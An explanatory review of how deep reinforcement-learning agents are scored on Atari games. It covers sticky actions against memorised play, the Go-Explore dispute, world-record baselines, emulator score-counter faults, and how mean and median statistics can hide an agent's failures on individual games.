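Bellemare and colleagues ran A3C on 60 games with and without the novelty bonus. These are some of the average scores:

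| Game | A3C | A3C with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Zaxxon | 121 | 7,956 |
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Enduro | 0 | 749 |
| Freeway | 0 | 27 |
| River Raid | 10,560 | 10,332 |
| Time Pilot | 7,417 | 3,816 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Up and Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |

A game counted as failed if the agent did not beat random play by at least 50%. Adding the bonus to A3C reduced its failures from 15 games to 10, but those 10 included Double Dunk and Ice Hockey, which it had not failed without the bonus. The bonus also cut A3C's score by half at H.E.R.O. and by three quarters at Up and Down.

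A bonus can harm an agent's play by competing with the game's own reward. In Freeway, the player walks a chicken across a busy road. Sasikumar found that the traffic produced so many new patterns that the agent earned enough bonus by standing still and watching it. The agent scored 0.0, while the same agent without the bonus scored 29.9. When Sasikumar reduced the bonus by about a third, the agent crossed the road as well as it had without the bonus.

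Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues compared exploration bonuses more carefully in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). They added several bonuses to a version of Rainbow, tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge, and trained every agent for the same 200 million frames. The bonuses helped on that game, where the count-based one reached about 5,000 points. On five of the six other hard-exploration games, they did no better than exploring by occasional random actions, and on easier games they usually lowered scores. Researchers who tuned and reported on Montezuma's Revenge had therefore made progress that was mostly specific to that game.

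Never Give Up, a later DeepMind agent, shows the same trade-off at a much higher level of skill. It learns a family of policies, some that explore widely and others that concentrate on points. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the agent doubled the performance of its base agent on the hard-exploration games and averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall, the first score above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features. Its median across the suite was 1,344%. Yet Badia and colleagues found that it did about as well as random play at Surround, in which two players try to trap each other, while R2D2, the agent it was built on, achieved the best possible score. They point to one shortcoming that may help explain such losses, which is that Never Give Up spent equal time on all its policies, however little some of them contributed to a given game.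 Their next agent, Agent57, adjusted the mix for each game.

### What a zero reveals

Fixing one cause of failure usually didn't fix the others. Novelty bonuses helped agents get far into Montezuma's Revenge but didn't help with Skiing or River Raid. Longer memory and weaker discounting address Skiing and Solaris, but they don't help an agent find a key it has never reached. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the failures had been scattered at random.

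The games in each cluster have less in common than the labels suggest. Ali Taïga and colleagues' results imply that some of the progress on hard-exploration games came from agents learning more from the few rewards they found rather than from searching better. A low score therefore doesn't show why an agent failed. To find out, researchers had to change the rewards or the starting point, or watch the agent play.

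Still, each persistent zero was evidence that the agent lacked an ability likely to matter elsewhere. An agent that can't find the first key in Montezuma's Revenge will probably struggle with any task that requires a long series of correct steps before any sign of success. A zero on one game in 57 hardly changes the average, but it is better evidence of where the agent will fail next than another thousand per cent at Video Pinball.

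## Memorised play, sticky actions and the dispute over Go-Explore

A high score can also mislead because an agent could earn it by memorising a game rather than learning to play it. The Atari 2600 has no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment starts every game from the same state. As Machado and colleagues point out, the same sequence of actions therefore always leads to the same result. An agent could score highly with an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that ignores what is on the screen.

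Such an agent would be little use elsewhere, since most real tasks never repeat exactly. Hausknecht and Stone demonstrated this weakness in 2015. They trained one version of an agent in the deterministic emulator and another with some randomness added, then tested both on 61 games. The first version did better when nothing varied, but its scores fell sharply under several mild kinds of randomness. Machado and colleagues reprint the results.

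### The Brute

Some of the researchers behind the benchmark built a program, the Brute, to exploit determinism on purpose. The Brute keeps a tree of every game it has played, which branches wherever it has tried different actions at the same point. It works as follows:

1. Start a game and follow the branch with the highest total score found so far.
2. Now and then, take a random action instead. If nothing in the tree follows that action, play at random until the game ends.
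3. Add the new game to the tree, along with the points earned at each step.
4. Work back from the end of the game to the start. The value of each action is the points it earned at once plus the value of the best known action at the next step.
5. Play again, following whichever branch now has the highest value.

Suppose the Brute's best game so far earned 500 points. On its next attempt, it repeats that game up to the halfway point and then makes a random move. If the new game ends with 700 points, the Brute tries to improve on the new sequence, but if it ends with 300, the Brute goes back to the old one. It needs to try each action only once, because the same action at the same point always has the same effect. The Brute also makes random moves less often at points it has visited many times, which concentrates its search on the later parts of its best games.

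The Brute treats every sequence of events as separate, so it never learns what a ball or an enemy is, and nothing it finds out at one point in a game helps it at another. Yet it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in a 2015 result cited by Machado and colleagues. In their own test of five games under different rules, it beat DQN on two. It did worst at Freeway, where it scored about 1 and DQN about 32, presumably because a chicken that moves at random almost never gets across the road.

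### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted randomness that would defeat memorisation without making the games harder for agents that react to the screen. They proposed sticky actions, which leave the games themselves unchanged. At every frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one.

With sticky actions, a new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time, and two or more frames late 6% of the time. At Atari's 60 frames a second, the average delay is about six thousandths of a second. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to this delay and change its action. In Q\*bert, where jumping off the pyramid loses a life, an agent can release the joystick before it lands near an edge, and the old command will probably not last long enough to make it jump off.

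A memorised sequence cannot adjust when an action takes effect late. The chance that 50 changes of action all take effect on the right frame is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, and a five-minute game can involve thousands of decisions.

Machado and colleagues trained each agent for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions. The random scores in this table come from the 2015 DQN tests.

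| Game | Random play | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions reduced the Brute to roughly the level of random play on all five games, while DQN's scores barely changed. This suggests that the Brute depended on the loophole and that DQN had made little use of it, at least on these games. A third agent, a simpler learner using hand-designed features, lost about a fifth of its score on Space Invaders. Sticky actions can therefore lower the score even of an agent that responds to the screen.

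### Why random starts were not enough

One earlier remedy, used in the 2015 DQN test, was to open each game with idle moves, known as no-ops. These give at most 31 different openings, and the game is deterministic from then on, so an agent could in principle memorise a sequence for each one. In Freeway, the idle moves make no difference.

Another remedy, known as human starts, is to begin each test game from a position that a human player has reached. This puts the agent in much more varied situations, but the rest of the game is still deterministic. Machado and colleagues write that methods like the Brute continue to perform well (presumably if they can practise from the same positions). The choice of positions also affects the scores. In Pong, an agent that starts late in the game can no longer earn the full 21 points.

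The occasional random actions in the 2015 test disrupt memorised sequences throughout the game, but they can also ruin a good agent's play, since a single random jump in Q\*bert may be fatal.

Human starts did lower DQN's results a great deal. van Hasselt and colleagues list a median of 47.5% and a mean of 122%, about half of what DQN scored with no-op starts. It would be easy to read this as proof that DQN had memorised its openings, but the tests differed in other ways:

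- Games lasted up to 5 minutes with no-op starts and up to 30 minutes with human starts.
- The two sets of DQN scores came from different papers.
- The human and random scores used to calculate the percentages were different as well.

Video Pinball shows how much the last of these can matter. In the human-start test, the human scored less than random play (15,641 points against 20,452), so the formula for human-normalised scores no longer makes sense for this game. Van Hasselt and colleagues list DQN at about −5% there, compared with 2,539% in the no-op test. That change accounts for 44% of the fall in DQN's mean, and Video Pinball and Boxing together account for more than two thirds.

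The fall in the median is better evidence that DQN played worse from unfamiliar positions, because no single game can move a median far. Double DQN's median fell less, from 115% to 88%. Van Hasselt and colleagues took this as a sign that Double DQN had learned skills that generalise, rather than a fixed sequence of steps.

### The other recommendations of 2018

Machado and colleagues proposed several rules besides sticky actions. Agents should not receive the number of lives left, because that information is specific to the game, and a training episode should end only when the game is over. All 18 actions should be available in every game, so that the agent has to learn which ones do anything. Researchers should return to the benchmark's original split between tuning games and test games. They should also measure training in frames instead of episodes, because good players' games often last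 longer, so a fixed number of episodes gives the fastest learners extra practice.

The rule about when to measure scores may have the greatest effect on the scores reported. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, at several fixed points, instead of the score of the best version found during training. In their results for the shooting game Centipede, the simpler learner averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames but only 1,189 after 200 million, which is below the 2,091 points that random play earned in 2015. DQN finished at 2,839. Reporting each agent's best version would make the simpler learner appear several times better than DQN and hide the later drop in its score.

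They then retrained DQN five times on each of 60 games under all the new rules. The last row of this table covers the 49 games in the original paper and combines the retrained agents' scores after 200 million frames with the human and random scores from 2015.

| Test of DQN | Mean | Median | Games at 75% or more | Games at 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts, 5 minutes, best version | 241% | 93.5% | 29 | 23 |
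| Human starts, 30 minutes | 122% | 47.5% | 19 | 14 |
| 2018 rules, 5 minutes, end of training | 172% | 72% | 21 | 18 |

DQN's claim to human-level play on more than half of the games did not hold in either of the later tests, even with the 75% threshold. Some of its largest percentages also disappeared. Under the 2018 rules, DQN scored 15,399 at Video Pinball, which is below the 2015 score for random play and comes to −82%. At Breakout it scored 35, down from 401.

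The table does not show how much each rule contributed. Sticky actions alone made little difference to DQN in the five-game comparison, so much of the fall probably came from the other changes. In Breakout, for instance, DQN averaged 75 points after 50 million frames and 35 after 200 million, so reporting the score from the end of training more than halved the result. Toromanoff and colleagues later tested Rainbow under the same rules.

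### How Go-Explore works

On 26 November 2018, researchers at Uber's AI laboratory announced average scores of more than 400,000 on Montezuma's Revenge and 21,000 on Pitfall. By their account, the best earlier averages were 11,347 and zero. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) described a two-phase method in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*.

The exploration phase searches for a sequence of actions that earns a high score, and it takes place in the deterministic emulator. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, called cells, with a saved copy of the emulator's state for each one. It then repeats four steps:

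1. Choose a cell from the archive.
2. Return to it by loading the saved state.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the new route to an old cell is better than the stored one, replace it.

In the basic version, a cell is a copy of the screen shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, so nearly identical screens count as the same cell. A second version uses domain knowledge, meaning facts the researchers supply about the particular game. For Montezuma's Revenge, hand-written code reads the explorer's position, room, level and keys from the screen, and each combination is a cell.

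Saved states make a long route much easier to find. If random play has a one-in-ten chance of completing each of five stages, it needs about 100,000 attempts to complete all five in a row. An agent that can save its progress after each stage needs about 50, or ten per stage. Go-Explore could also return to a cell by replaying the actions that led there, which works in a deterministic game but takes longer. Lehman and colleagues found that loading saved states let them solve the first level 45 times faster.

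The exploration phase uses no neural network and produces only sequences of actions, which fail if anything changes. In the second phase, called robustification, a network learns to play from the screen by practising on those sequences. This phase uses a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method of working backwards through a recorded game, with Go-Explore's own sequences instead of a human's.

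Without domain knowledge, the resulting networks averaged 35,410 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about three times the earlier record. With it, they averaged 469,209, and some passed 2 million, above the human world record of 1,219,200. The announcement opened with the larger figures and stated further down that they depended on domain knowledge. The difference was even greater on Pitfall, where Go-Explore without domain knowledge found 22 rooms but no rewards, which shows that saved states alone do not make every game easy.

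### The objections and the December retests

The Register (2018) reported two days later that not everyone was convinced, because the method worked only if the game was deterministic. The objection applies to both testing and training. The only randomness in the test was up to 30 idle moves at the start. The agent that held the earlier record had trained under randomness, without being able to load saved states, so the announcement compared methods that had faced different problems.

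Lehman and colleagues responded in two notes added to the announcement. They said they had followed the usual practice since 2015 and had not known of a shift towards sticky actions, but they agreed that sticky actions made a better test. They first tested their existing networks with sticky actions, then repeated the second phase with sticky actions included.

| Average score | No-op test, November | Same networks, sticky actions | Retrained with sticky actions |
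|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, no domain knowledge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, domain knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

Without retraining, the networks lost between 45% and 85% of their scores. They had passed a test with random no-op starts and were still fragile, which confirms Machado and colleagues' criticism of that test. The criticism did not overturn the result, however, because all three scores remained above the earlier records. Retraining recovered most of the loss in two of the three cases.

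The retests left the objection about training unanswered, since the exploration phase still took place in a deterministic emulator with saved states.

### The 2021 results

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, tested a revised version of Go-Explore on eleven games. They chose games that other researchers had classed as hard to explore, or on which no agent tested with sticky actions had yet beaten the human average. They used sticky actions in the second phase of training and in the test. These are the average scores without domain knowledge:

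| Game | Best earlier agent | Average human | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 1,383 | 2,630 | 197,376 |
| Bowling | 69 | 160 | 260 |
| Centipede | 10,166 | 12,017 | 1,422,628 |
| Freeway | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 7,588 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −4,336 | −3,660 |
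| Solaris | 3,282 | 12,326 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 1,916 | 1,187 | 2,281 |

Go-Explore beat the human average on all eleven games, though only narrowly on Pitfall. Earlier agents had failed at some of these games for quite different reasons, such as the late reward in Skiing. In Bowling, Go-Explore scored nearly four times the earlier best, which fits the explanation that clipped rewards had been holding agents back. Instead of clipping rewards, Ecoffet and colleagues rescaled them in each game, based on what the exploration phase had found.

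They also handled selection more carefully than most earlier researchers. They still chose the version of each network with the best test scores, but then retested it on 1,000 new games so that a lucky first test could not inflate the published score.

With domain knowledge, Go-Explore averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 on Pitfall, where the maximum is about 112,000. The Montezuma's Revenge score depends heavily on the time limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours, because an agent can reach a point where it can repeat the last level indefinitely. Without the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play.

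Ecoffet and colleagues also built a policy-based version that doesn't use saved states and can learn under randomness from the start. It trains a single network to reach any cell it is given as a goal by following the best chain of cells found so far. The same network can then help with exploration, and it eventually discovered more than four times as many new cells as random actions did. Once the network has learned to get past an obstacle, it no longer has to do so by luck each time.

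The policy-based version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. Both scores are far above the earlier records, so Go-Explore's success did not depend entirely on saved states. But with the same kind of domain knowledge, the saved-state version scored about 18 times as high on Montezuma's Revenge and about five times as high on Pitfall. The policy-based version's scores were still rising when training stopped, so more training might have narrowed the gap. The researchers tested this version only with domain knowledge, so the results don't show how well Go-Explore would have done with neither domain knowledge nor saved states.

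### Must training conditions match test conditions?

Lehman and colleagues argued that whether training should include randomness depends on what the benchmark is supposed to represent. Reinforcement learning needs huge amounts of experience, and an agent may do dangerous things while it learns, so they expected most practical applications to train in simulators. A simulator can usually be made deterministic and can save its state. They saw no reason to forbid training that uses these features if the aim is, for example, a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster, as long as the finished robot copes with randomness. They accepted that an agent learning directly in the real world must face randomness from the start. They therefore proposed two versions of the benchmark, one with randomness only in the test and one with randomness in training as well, and acknowledged that they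 had no result on the second.

Critics of Go-Explore also have a good case. Researchers use Atari games to compare learning methods, and a method that can reload any earlier position has an advantage that the other methods did not use. A route found in a deterministic game may also depend on luck that no player could reliably repeat. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that this could happen but say it was not a major problem in their experiments. Their robotics evidence does not settle the matter, because it also comes from simulation. A robot arm trained with Go-Explore learned to put an object on a chosen shelf in 99% of simulated trials.

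The published standard supports the stricter view. Ecoffet and colleagues say their tests followed community standards and cite Machado and colleagues, who had proposed sticky actions as "a standard training and evaluation protocol". Go-Explore met that standard for test conditions but not for training. The 2018 rules also score an agent on its play during training, which makes little sense for Go-Explore because its first phase is a search, with no player to score.

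Both sides can be right, because they are judging different claims. The 2021 scores are good evidence that the finished networks play these games well under mild randomness, but weaker evidence that Go-Explore is a better way to learn in an environment that cannot be restored to an earlier state. The policy-based scores are the relevant ones for that second claim.

By 2021, Go-Explore's developers were raising a similar objection to DeepMind's Agent57, which had just beaten the tester on every game in the suite. Ecoffet and colleagues noted that Agent57 had been evaluated under "easier, mostly deterministic conditions". They excluded all results without sticky actions from their comparison, so their table gives the best earlier Pitfall score as zero, even though Never Give Up had averaged 8,400.

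The Go-Explore researchers claimed to have solved every previously unsolved game, but they trained networks for only eleven games because the second phase required too much computation to run on all 55 that they explored. For the other 44, they relied on other researchers' agents to show that a robust player was possible. Go-Explore beat human scores on those 44 games only with fixed sequences of actions in a deterministic emulator, which is the kind of success that sticky actions were meant to rule out.

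## Human world records as the baseline

Sticky actions help show whether an agent really plays a game, but how good its play looks still depends on the human it is compared with. In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues argued that the tester's scores were too low to support any claim of superhuman play. They proposed a stricter benchmark, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning), with a world-record baseline, in which the best registered human score counts as 100%. They found records for 58 of their 61 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video-game records.

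### How far the records exceed the tester's scores

On the tester scale, the world records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, then the leading agent, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. These are some of the scores behind the comparison:

| Game | Random | Tester | Record | Record on the tester scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.3 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% |
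| Private Eye | 34 | 69,571 | 101,800 | 146% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 2,974% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 4,320% |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | 40,547% |
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | about 4.6 million % |

Video Pinball distorts this mean as badly as it distorted DQN's. It accounts for about 85% of the total, and the mean falls to about 14,700% without it. The median is the better guide, and it is still 22 times Rainbow's.

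Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the human scores in the table to the 2015 DQN paper, but they match the later set, from games of up to 30 minutes. The same confusion recurs in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, which attributes a human Seaquest score of 42,055 to Mnih and colleagues, whose tester averaged 20,182 in 2015.

A single result can look very different on the two scales. Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow that Toromanoff and colleagues built, scored 10,110 points at Space Invaders:

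tester scale: 100 × (10,110 − 136) / (1,669 − 136) = 651%

record scale: 100 × (10,110 − 136) / (621,535 − 136) = 1.6%

The same agent scored 175 points at Breakout, which is 600% on the tester scale and 20% on the record scale. The agent looks about equally strong at the two games on the tester scale, but about twelve times as strong at Breakout on the record scale.

### Rainbow under stricter rules

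Toromanoff and colleagues converted Rainbow's published scores to the world-record scale. They then retrained Rainbow under most of the 2018 rules, including sticky actions, but kept the original test's 30-minute limit.

| Rainbow on the record scale | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| Retrained under stricter rules | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |

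The median fell by 1.59 points. When DQN and Rainbow follow the same rules, the gap between them is 1.8 points, so the six improvements that turn DQN into Rainbow made barely more difference than the change of rules did.

The rules may not explain the whole drop. The published scores came from the best version of each agent, while the new ones are averages over 100 consecutive training games. Toromanoff and colleagues also used their own version of the program, which they checked against the original on only some of the games. Chance is a less likely explanation, because when they trained on 14 of the games five times each, the median for those games had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

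### Time limits

Machado and colleagues had kept a limit of 5 minutes per game, while many other researchers allowed 30. SABER has no limit in principle, though in practice games end after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues report the same agents' results under each rule:

| Time limit | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow: games above the record | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean | Rainbow-IQN: games above the record |
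|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Even without a time limit, Rainbow-IQN covered only about 3% of the gap between random play and the human world record on a typical game. Its mean across games is ten times higher, largely because of a few games that it never loses. It was still scoring at Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours, so Toromanoff and colleagues set its result in each to 200%. Those three games account for about a third of the mean. It beat the record in only one other game, Up and Down.

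A time limit makes strong agents harder to tell apart. In an easy game such as Atlantis or Enduro, a good agent never dies and earns points at a steady rate, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Agents that survive until time runs out all finish with nearly the same score, and the small differences between their scores are a poor measure of skill. Toromanoff and colleagues found this pattern in the published Atlantis and Video Pinball scores of Rainbow and two other agents. The pattern affects more games as agents improve.

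Time limits also cause mistakes. The highest Atlantis score that Toromanoff and colleagues found in the literature was 2,311,815, from the 2017 paper that introduced the proximal policy optimization algorithm. They concluded that the score was almost certainly wrong, because it seemed impossible to earn that many points in 30 minutes. The team that developed another agent, C51, had made the same mistake and later published a correction.

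### Faults in the emulator

Without the limit, some games may never end. In Battle Zone, and less often in Yars' Revenge, the emulator can get stuck in a state where the agent earns no points, even after more than 20 hours of random actions. One such game can ruin a whole training run. SABER therefore ends any game once the agent has gone five minutes without a reward.

Scores can also understate the best agents. In Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the score counter rolls over at one million, and the emulator reports this to the agent as a loss of a million points. An agent that earned 1,200,000 points would finish with 200,000, below a weaker agent that died at 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed the fault when their agent's Asterix scores climbed to a million and then collapsed to apparently random values, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. They saw the same pattern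 in Rainbow's published Asterix scores. They recommend ignoring any loss of more than 1,000 points, because no real penalty in the 61 games is larger than that.

The fault that returns scores to zero matters more when agents are compared with human world records. The records are about 6 million points for Defender and 89 million for Video Pinball, which an agent can never match if its score keeps resetting.

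### Which human to compare with

The tester baseline has two advantages. The tester played on the same emulator as the agent, and both scores are averages over many games. The main objection is that the tester practiced for only two hours. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, argues that this baseline underestimates human ability and that calling an agent superhuman for beating it is misleading.

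Researchers disagree about what kind of player the baseline represents. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* calls the scores "professional-human", while Toromanoff and colleagues call them a beginner's. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lists them under "Average Human". *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the baseline as a human given two hours of gameplay. This description is the most useful because readers can see from it what the agent has beaten.

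World records are a better baseline for claims of "superhuman" play. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that researchers tested their Go and StarCraft systems against top professional players. An agent that scores 10,000 at Space Invaders is not superhuman if people have scored 600,000.

The records have weaknesses too:

- **Best against average.** A record is someone's best game out of an unknown number, while an agent's score is an average. An agent exactly as good as the record holder would usually score below 100%.
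- **A different champion for each game.** Records come from a few people who chose a game and presumably practised it for years. Probably nobody could reach 100% on all 58, so an agent that did would be far more versatile than any human player.
- **Uneven competition.** The record is about 7 times the tester's level at Up and Down and about 480 times at Kangaroo. Part of that difference comes from how the games award points, but some records may be low simply because few people tried to beat them.
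- **Endurance.** Many records took several hours of play. An agent that never tires can pass a record by continuing after a person would have stopped.
- **Estimated scores.** For Boxing, Enduro, Pong and Skiing, Toromanoff and colleagues had to work out the points from other information, such as the distance driven in Enduro.

Some newer benchmarks use a human standard between these extremes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores AI agents on how few actions they need, compared with people, to complete interactive puzzle environments. Its developers tested ten members of the public on each environment. For each level, they ranked the people who finished it by number of actions and used someone in the middle of the ranking as the baseline, such as the third best of four or five. One exceptional player can't move this baseline much, but it is still somewhat selective because it excludes people who failed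 the level.

Neither Atari baseline accounts for differences in practice time between agents and humans. DQN had 38 days of play, and Fan calculates that Agent57's 100 billion frames equal 52.7 years, longer than Atari games had existed at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers forecast when AI would reach various milestones, including separate ones for skill and speed of learning. One is to beat professional testers on all Atari games, and another is to beat novices on half of the games after only 20 minutes of play.

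The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. The tester's scores can support a claim that an agent plays competently, as long as the researchers mention the two hours of practice. To claim superhuman play, they should compare the agent with the human world records, in games played without a short time limit. To claim that an agent learns as fast as people do, they should compare it with people who have had the same amount of practice. Evaluators of biological risk have to make a similar choice between novices and experts.

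### Later agents against the records

Agents have improved much since Rainbow. Fan and colleagues list scores on 57 games for several later agents and for their own agent, LBC, which combines three learned policies and adjusts the mix as it trains. MEME is the agent from *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. The last two columns are calculated from Fan and colleagues' tables.

| Agent | Training frames | Median, tester scale | Games at or above the record | Median, record scale | Games below 10% of the record |
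|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 (2020) | 100 billion | 1,933% | 18 | 44% | 10 |
| MEME (2022) | 1 billion | 1,225% | 16 | 48% | 13 |
| LBC (2023) | 1 billion | 1,666% | 24 | 65% | 15 |

The choice of baseline changes the order of the agents. Agent57 has the highest median on the tester scale and the lowest on the record scale. Changing the baseline doesn't affect which agent wins at a particular game, but it does affect which games fall in the middle and so determine the median. Part of Agent57's lead on the tester scale also comes from reporting its best scores during training. Fan and colleagues say that LBC's median would be 1,934%, level with Agent57's, if it were calculated the same way.

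Only 17 of LBC's 24 records are clear wins, all achieved without sticky actions. Four of the others are exact ties, including Pong and Boxing, where no higher score is possible. At Seaquest, LBC beat the record by one point. The remaining two are Double Dunk and Tennis, for which Toromanoff and colleagues had found no registered record.

LBC's win at Enduro may also come from a game longer than the stated limit of 30 minutes. LBC scored 14,333 points, about six times as many as Agent57 or MEME. Its Atlantis score of 3.8 million, which is not one of the 24 wins, is well above the score that Toromanoff and colleagues considered impossible in 30 minutes.

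Other scores may understate LBC's skill. It scored exactly 999,999 on seven games, which looks more like a limit of the score counter than of its ability. On three of those games (Phoenix, Road Runner and Video Pinball), the human record is above two million.

The most recent summary, in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, gives LBC a mean of 76.67% on the record scale and notes that no agent has reached 80%. That mean follows SABER in capping each game at 200%, so a score well above the record in one game can still make up for a failure in another. With a cap of 100%, LBC's mean falls to about 57%, almost the same as Agent57's.

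*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* also describes agents as "now competent across all games". That is not true of LBC, which scored below the tester on six games, even though it matched or beat more records than any other agent in the table. On Pitfall it averaged −1 point, while the human average is 6,464.

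## Agent57 and MuZero: average scores against the weakest games

Two earlier DeepMind agents show the difference between average and worst results more clearly than LBC does, because MuZero had better average scores but Agent57 had no failures.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that plans ahead. Its network learns to predict the result of each action and the points it would bring. To choose each action in an Atari game, MuZero runs 50 simulations of possible continuations. The same algorithm matched DeepMind's best program at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules in advance.

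On Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported a record mean and a record median, and noted that MuZero beat R2D2, the previous leader, on 42 of the 57 games. They did not mention in the main text that it fell below the tester on six. Those results are in an appendix, in a table of scores for every game. Agent57, which Badia and colleagues announced four months later, beat the tester on all six:

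| Game | Random | Tester | MuZero | Agent57 | MuZero, normalised | Agent57, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 9,352 | 0% | 197% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 | 3% | 284% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 79,716 | 22% | 115% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −4,203 | −101% | 101% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | 44,200 | −11% | 387% |
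| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 2,624 | 0% | 221% |

At Skiing, MuZero scored as far below random play as the human tester scored above it. It failed at the same six games when tests began from positions that human players had reached, so the failures were not due to the starting state.

### Two rankings from one set of scores

The table below gives the main comparison from the published version of the Agent57 paper. R2D2 (bandit) is a variant of R2D2 that Badia and colleagues built to test one component of Agent57 on its own.

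| Statistic | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 (bandit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,999% | 5,462% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,041% | 2,358% |
| 40th percentile | 1,091% | 1,173% | 1,299% |
| 30th percentile | 615% | 503% | 648% |
| 20th percentile | 325% | 171% | 304% |
| 10th percentile | 184% | 76% | 117% |
| 5th percentile | 116.67% | 0.03% | 93.25% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% | 96.9% |
| Games above the tester | 57 | 51 | 54 |

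Agent57 has the lowest mean and median of the three agents, but it is the only one with no failures. MuZero scores higher than Agent57 at the 40th percentile and above, and lower at the 30th percentile and below, so their order depends on whether one compares the stronger two thirds of each agent's games or the weaker third.

### What one game can do to a mean

With 57 games, a change of 57 percentage points on one game moves the mean by one point. MuZero scored 28,487% on Time Pilot, its best game, which alone contributes 500 points to its mean. Its zero on Venture lowers its mean by 1.8 points (100 / 57) compared with playing at the tester's level. If MuZero had matched the tester on all six failed games, its mean would have risen by only 12 points.

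The Time Pilot percentage is so large because the tester beat random play by only 1,661 points. Another 1,661 points there, an improvement of about a third of one per cent, would have raised MuZero's mean as much as going from zero to the tester's level at Venture. The mean also depends heavily on which human score is used. These percentages use a tester score of 5,229 at Time Pilot, while the 2015 DQN table has 5,925. Using the 2015 score would lower MuZero's mean by 148 percentage points, twelve times as much as fixing all six failures would raise it.

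Skiing barely registers in a mean even when an agent plays it perfectly. The best possible score is −3,272, which comes to:

100 × (−3,272 + 17,098) / (−4,337 + 17,098) = 108%

Going from random play to a perfect run on the game would raise an agent's mean score by 1.9 points, so a research team that cared only about the mean would have had little reason to work on it.

A single game can also decide which agent has the higher mean. R2D2 (bandit) scored about 57,700% on James Bond, which adds 1,013 points to its mean, while the same game adds 263 points to MuZero's. On the other 56 games, MuZero has the higher mean.

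### Two misplaced digits

Two copying errors in the first version of the Agent57 paper show how these statistics respond to changes in individual scores. Badia and colleagues copied two of MuZero's scores with an extra digit, giving it 4,549,994 points instead of 454,994 at Beam Rider and 6,785,559 instead of 678,559 at Asteroids. MuZero's normalised score at Beam Rider rose from 2,745% to 27,469%. The paper reported a mean of 5,662% and a median of 2,382% for MuZero, well above the figures in the table.

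The two errors added 663 points to the mean, about 55 times what MuZero would have gained by reaching the tester's level on every game it failed. The median is less sensitive to such errors, but it still rose by 340 points because the Asteroids error moved that game from the lower to the upper half of the ranking. The capped mean, the 5th percentile and the count of games did not change, because MuZero was far above the tester on both games with or without the extra digit.

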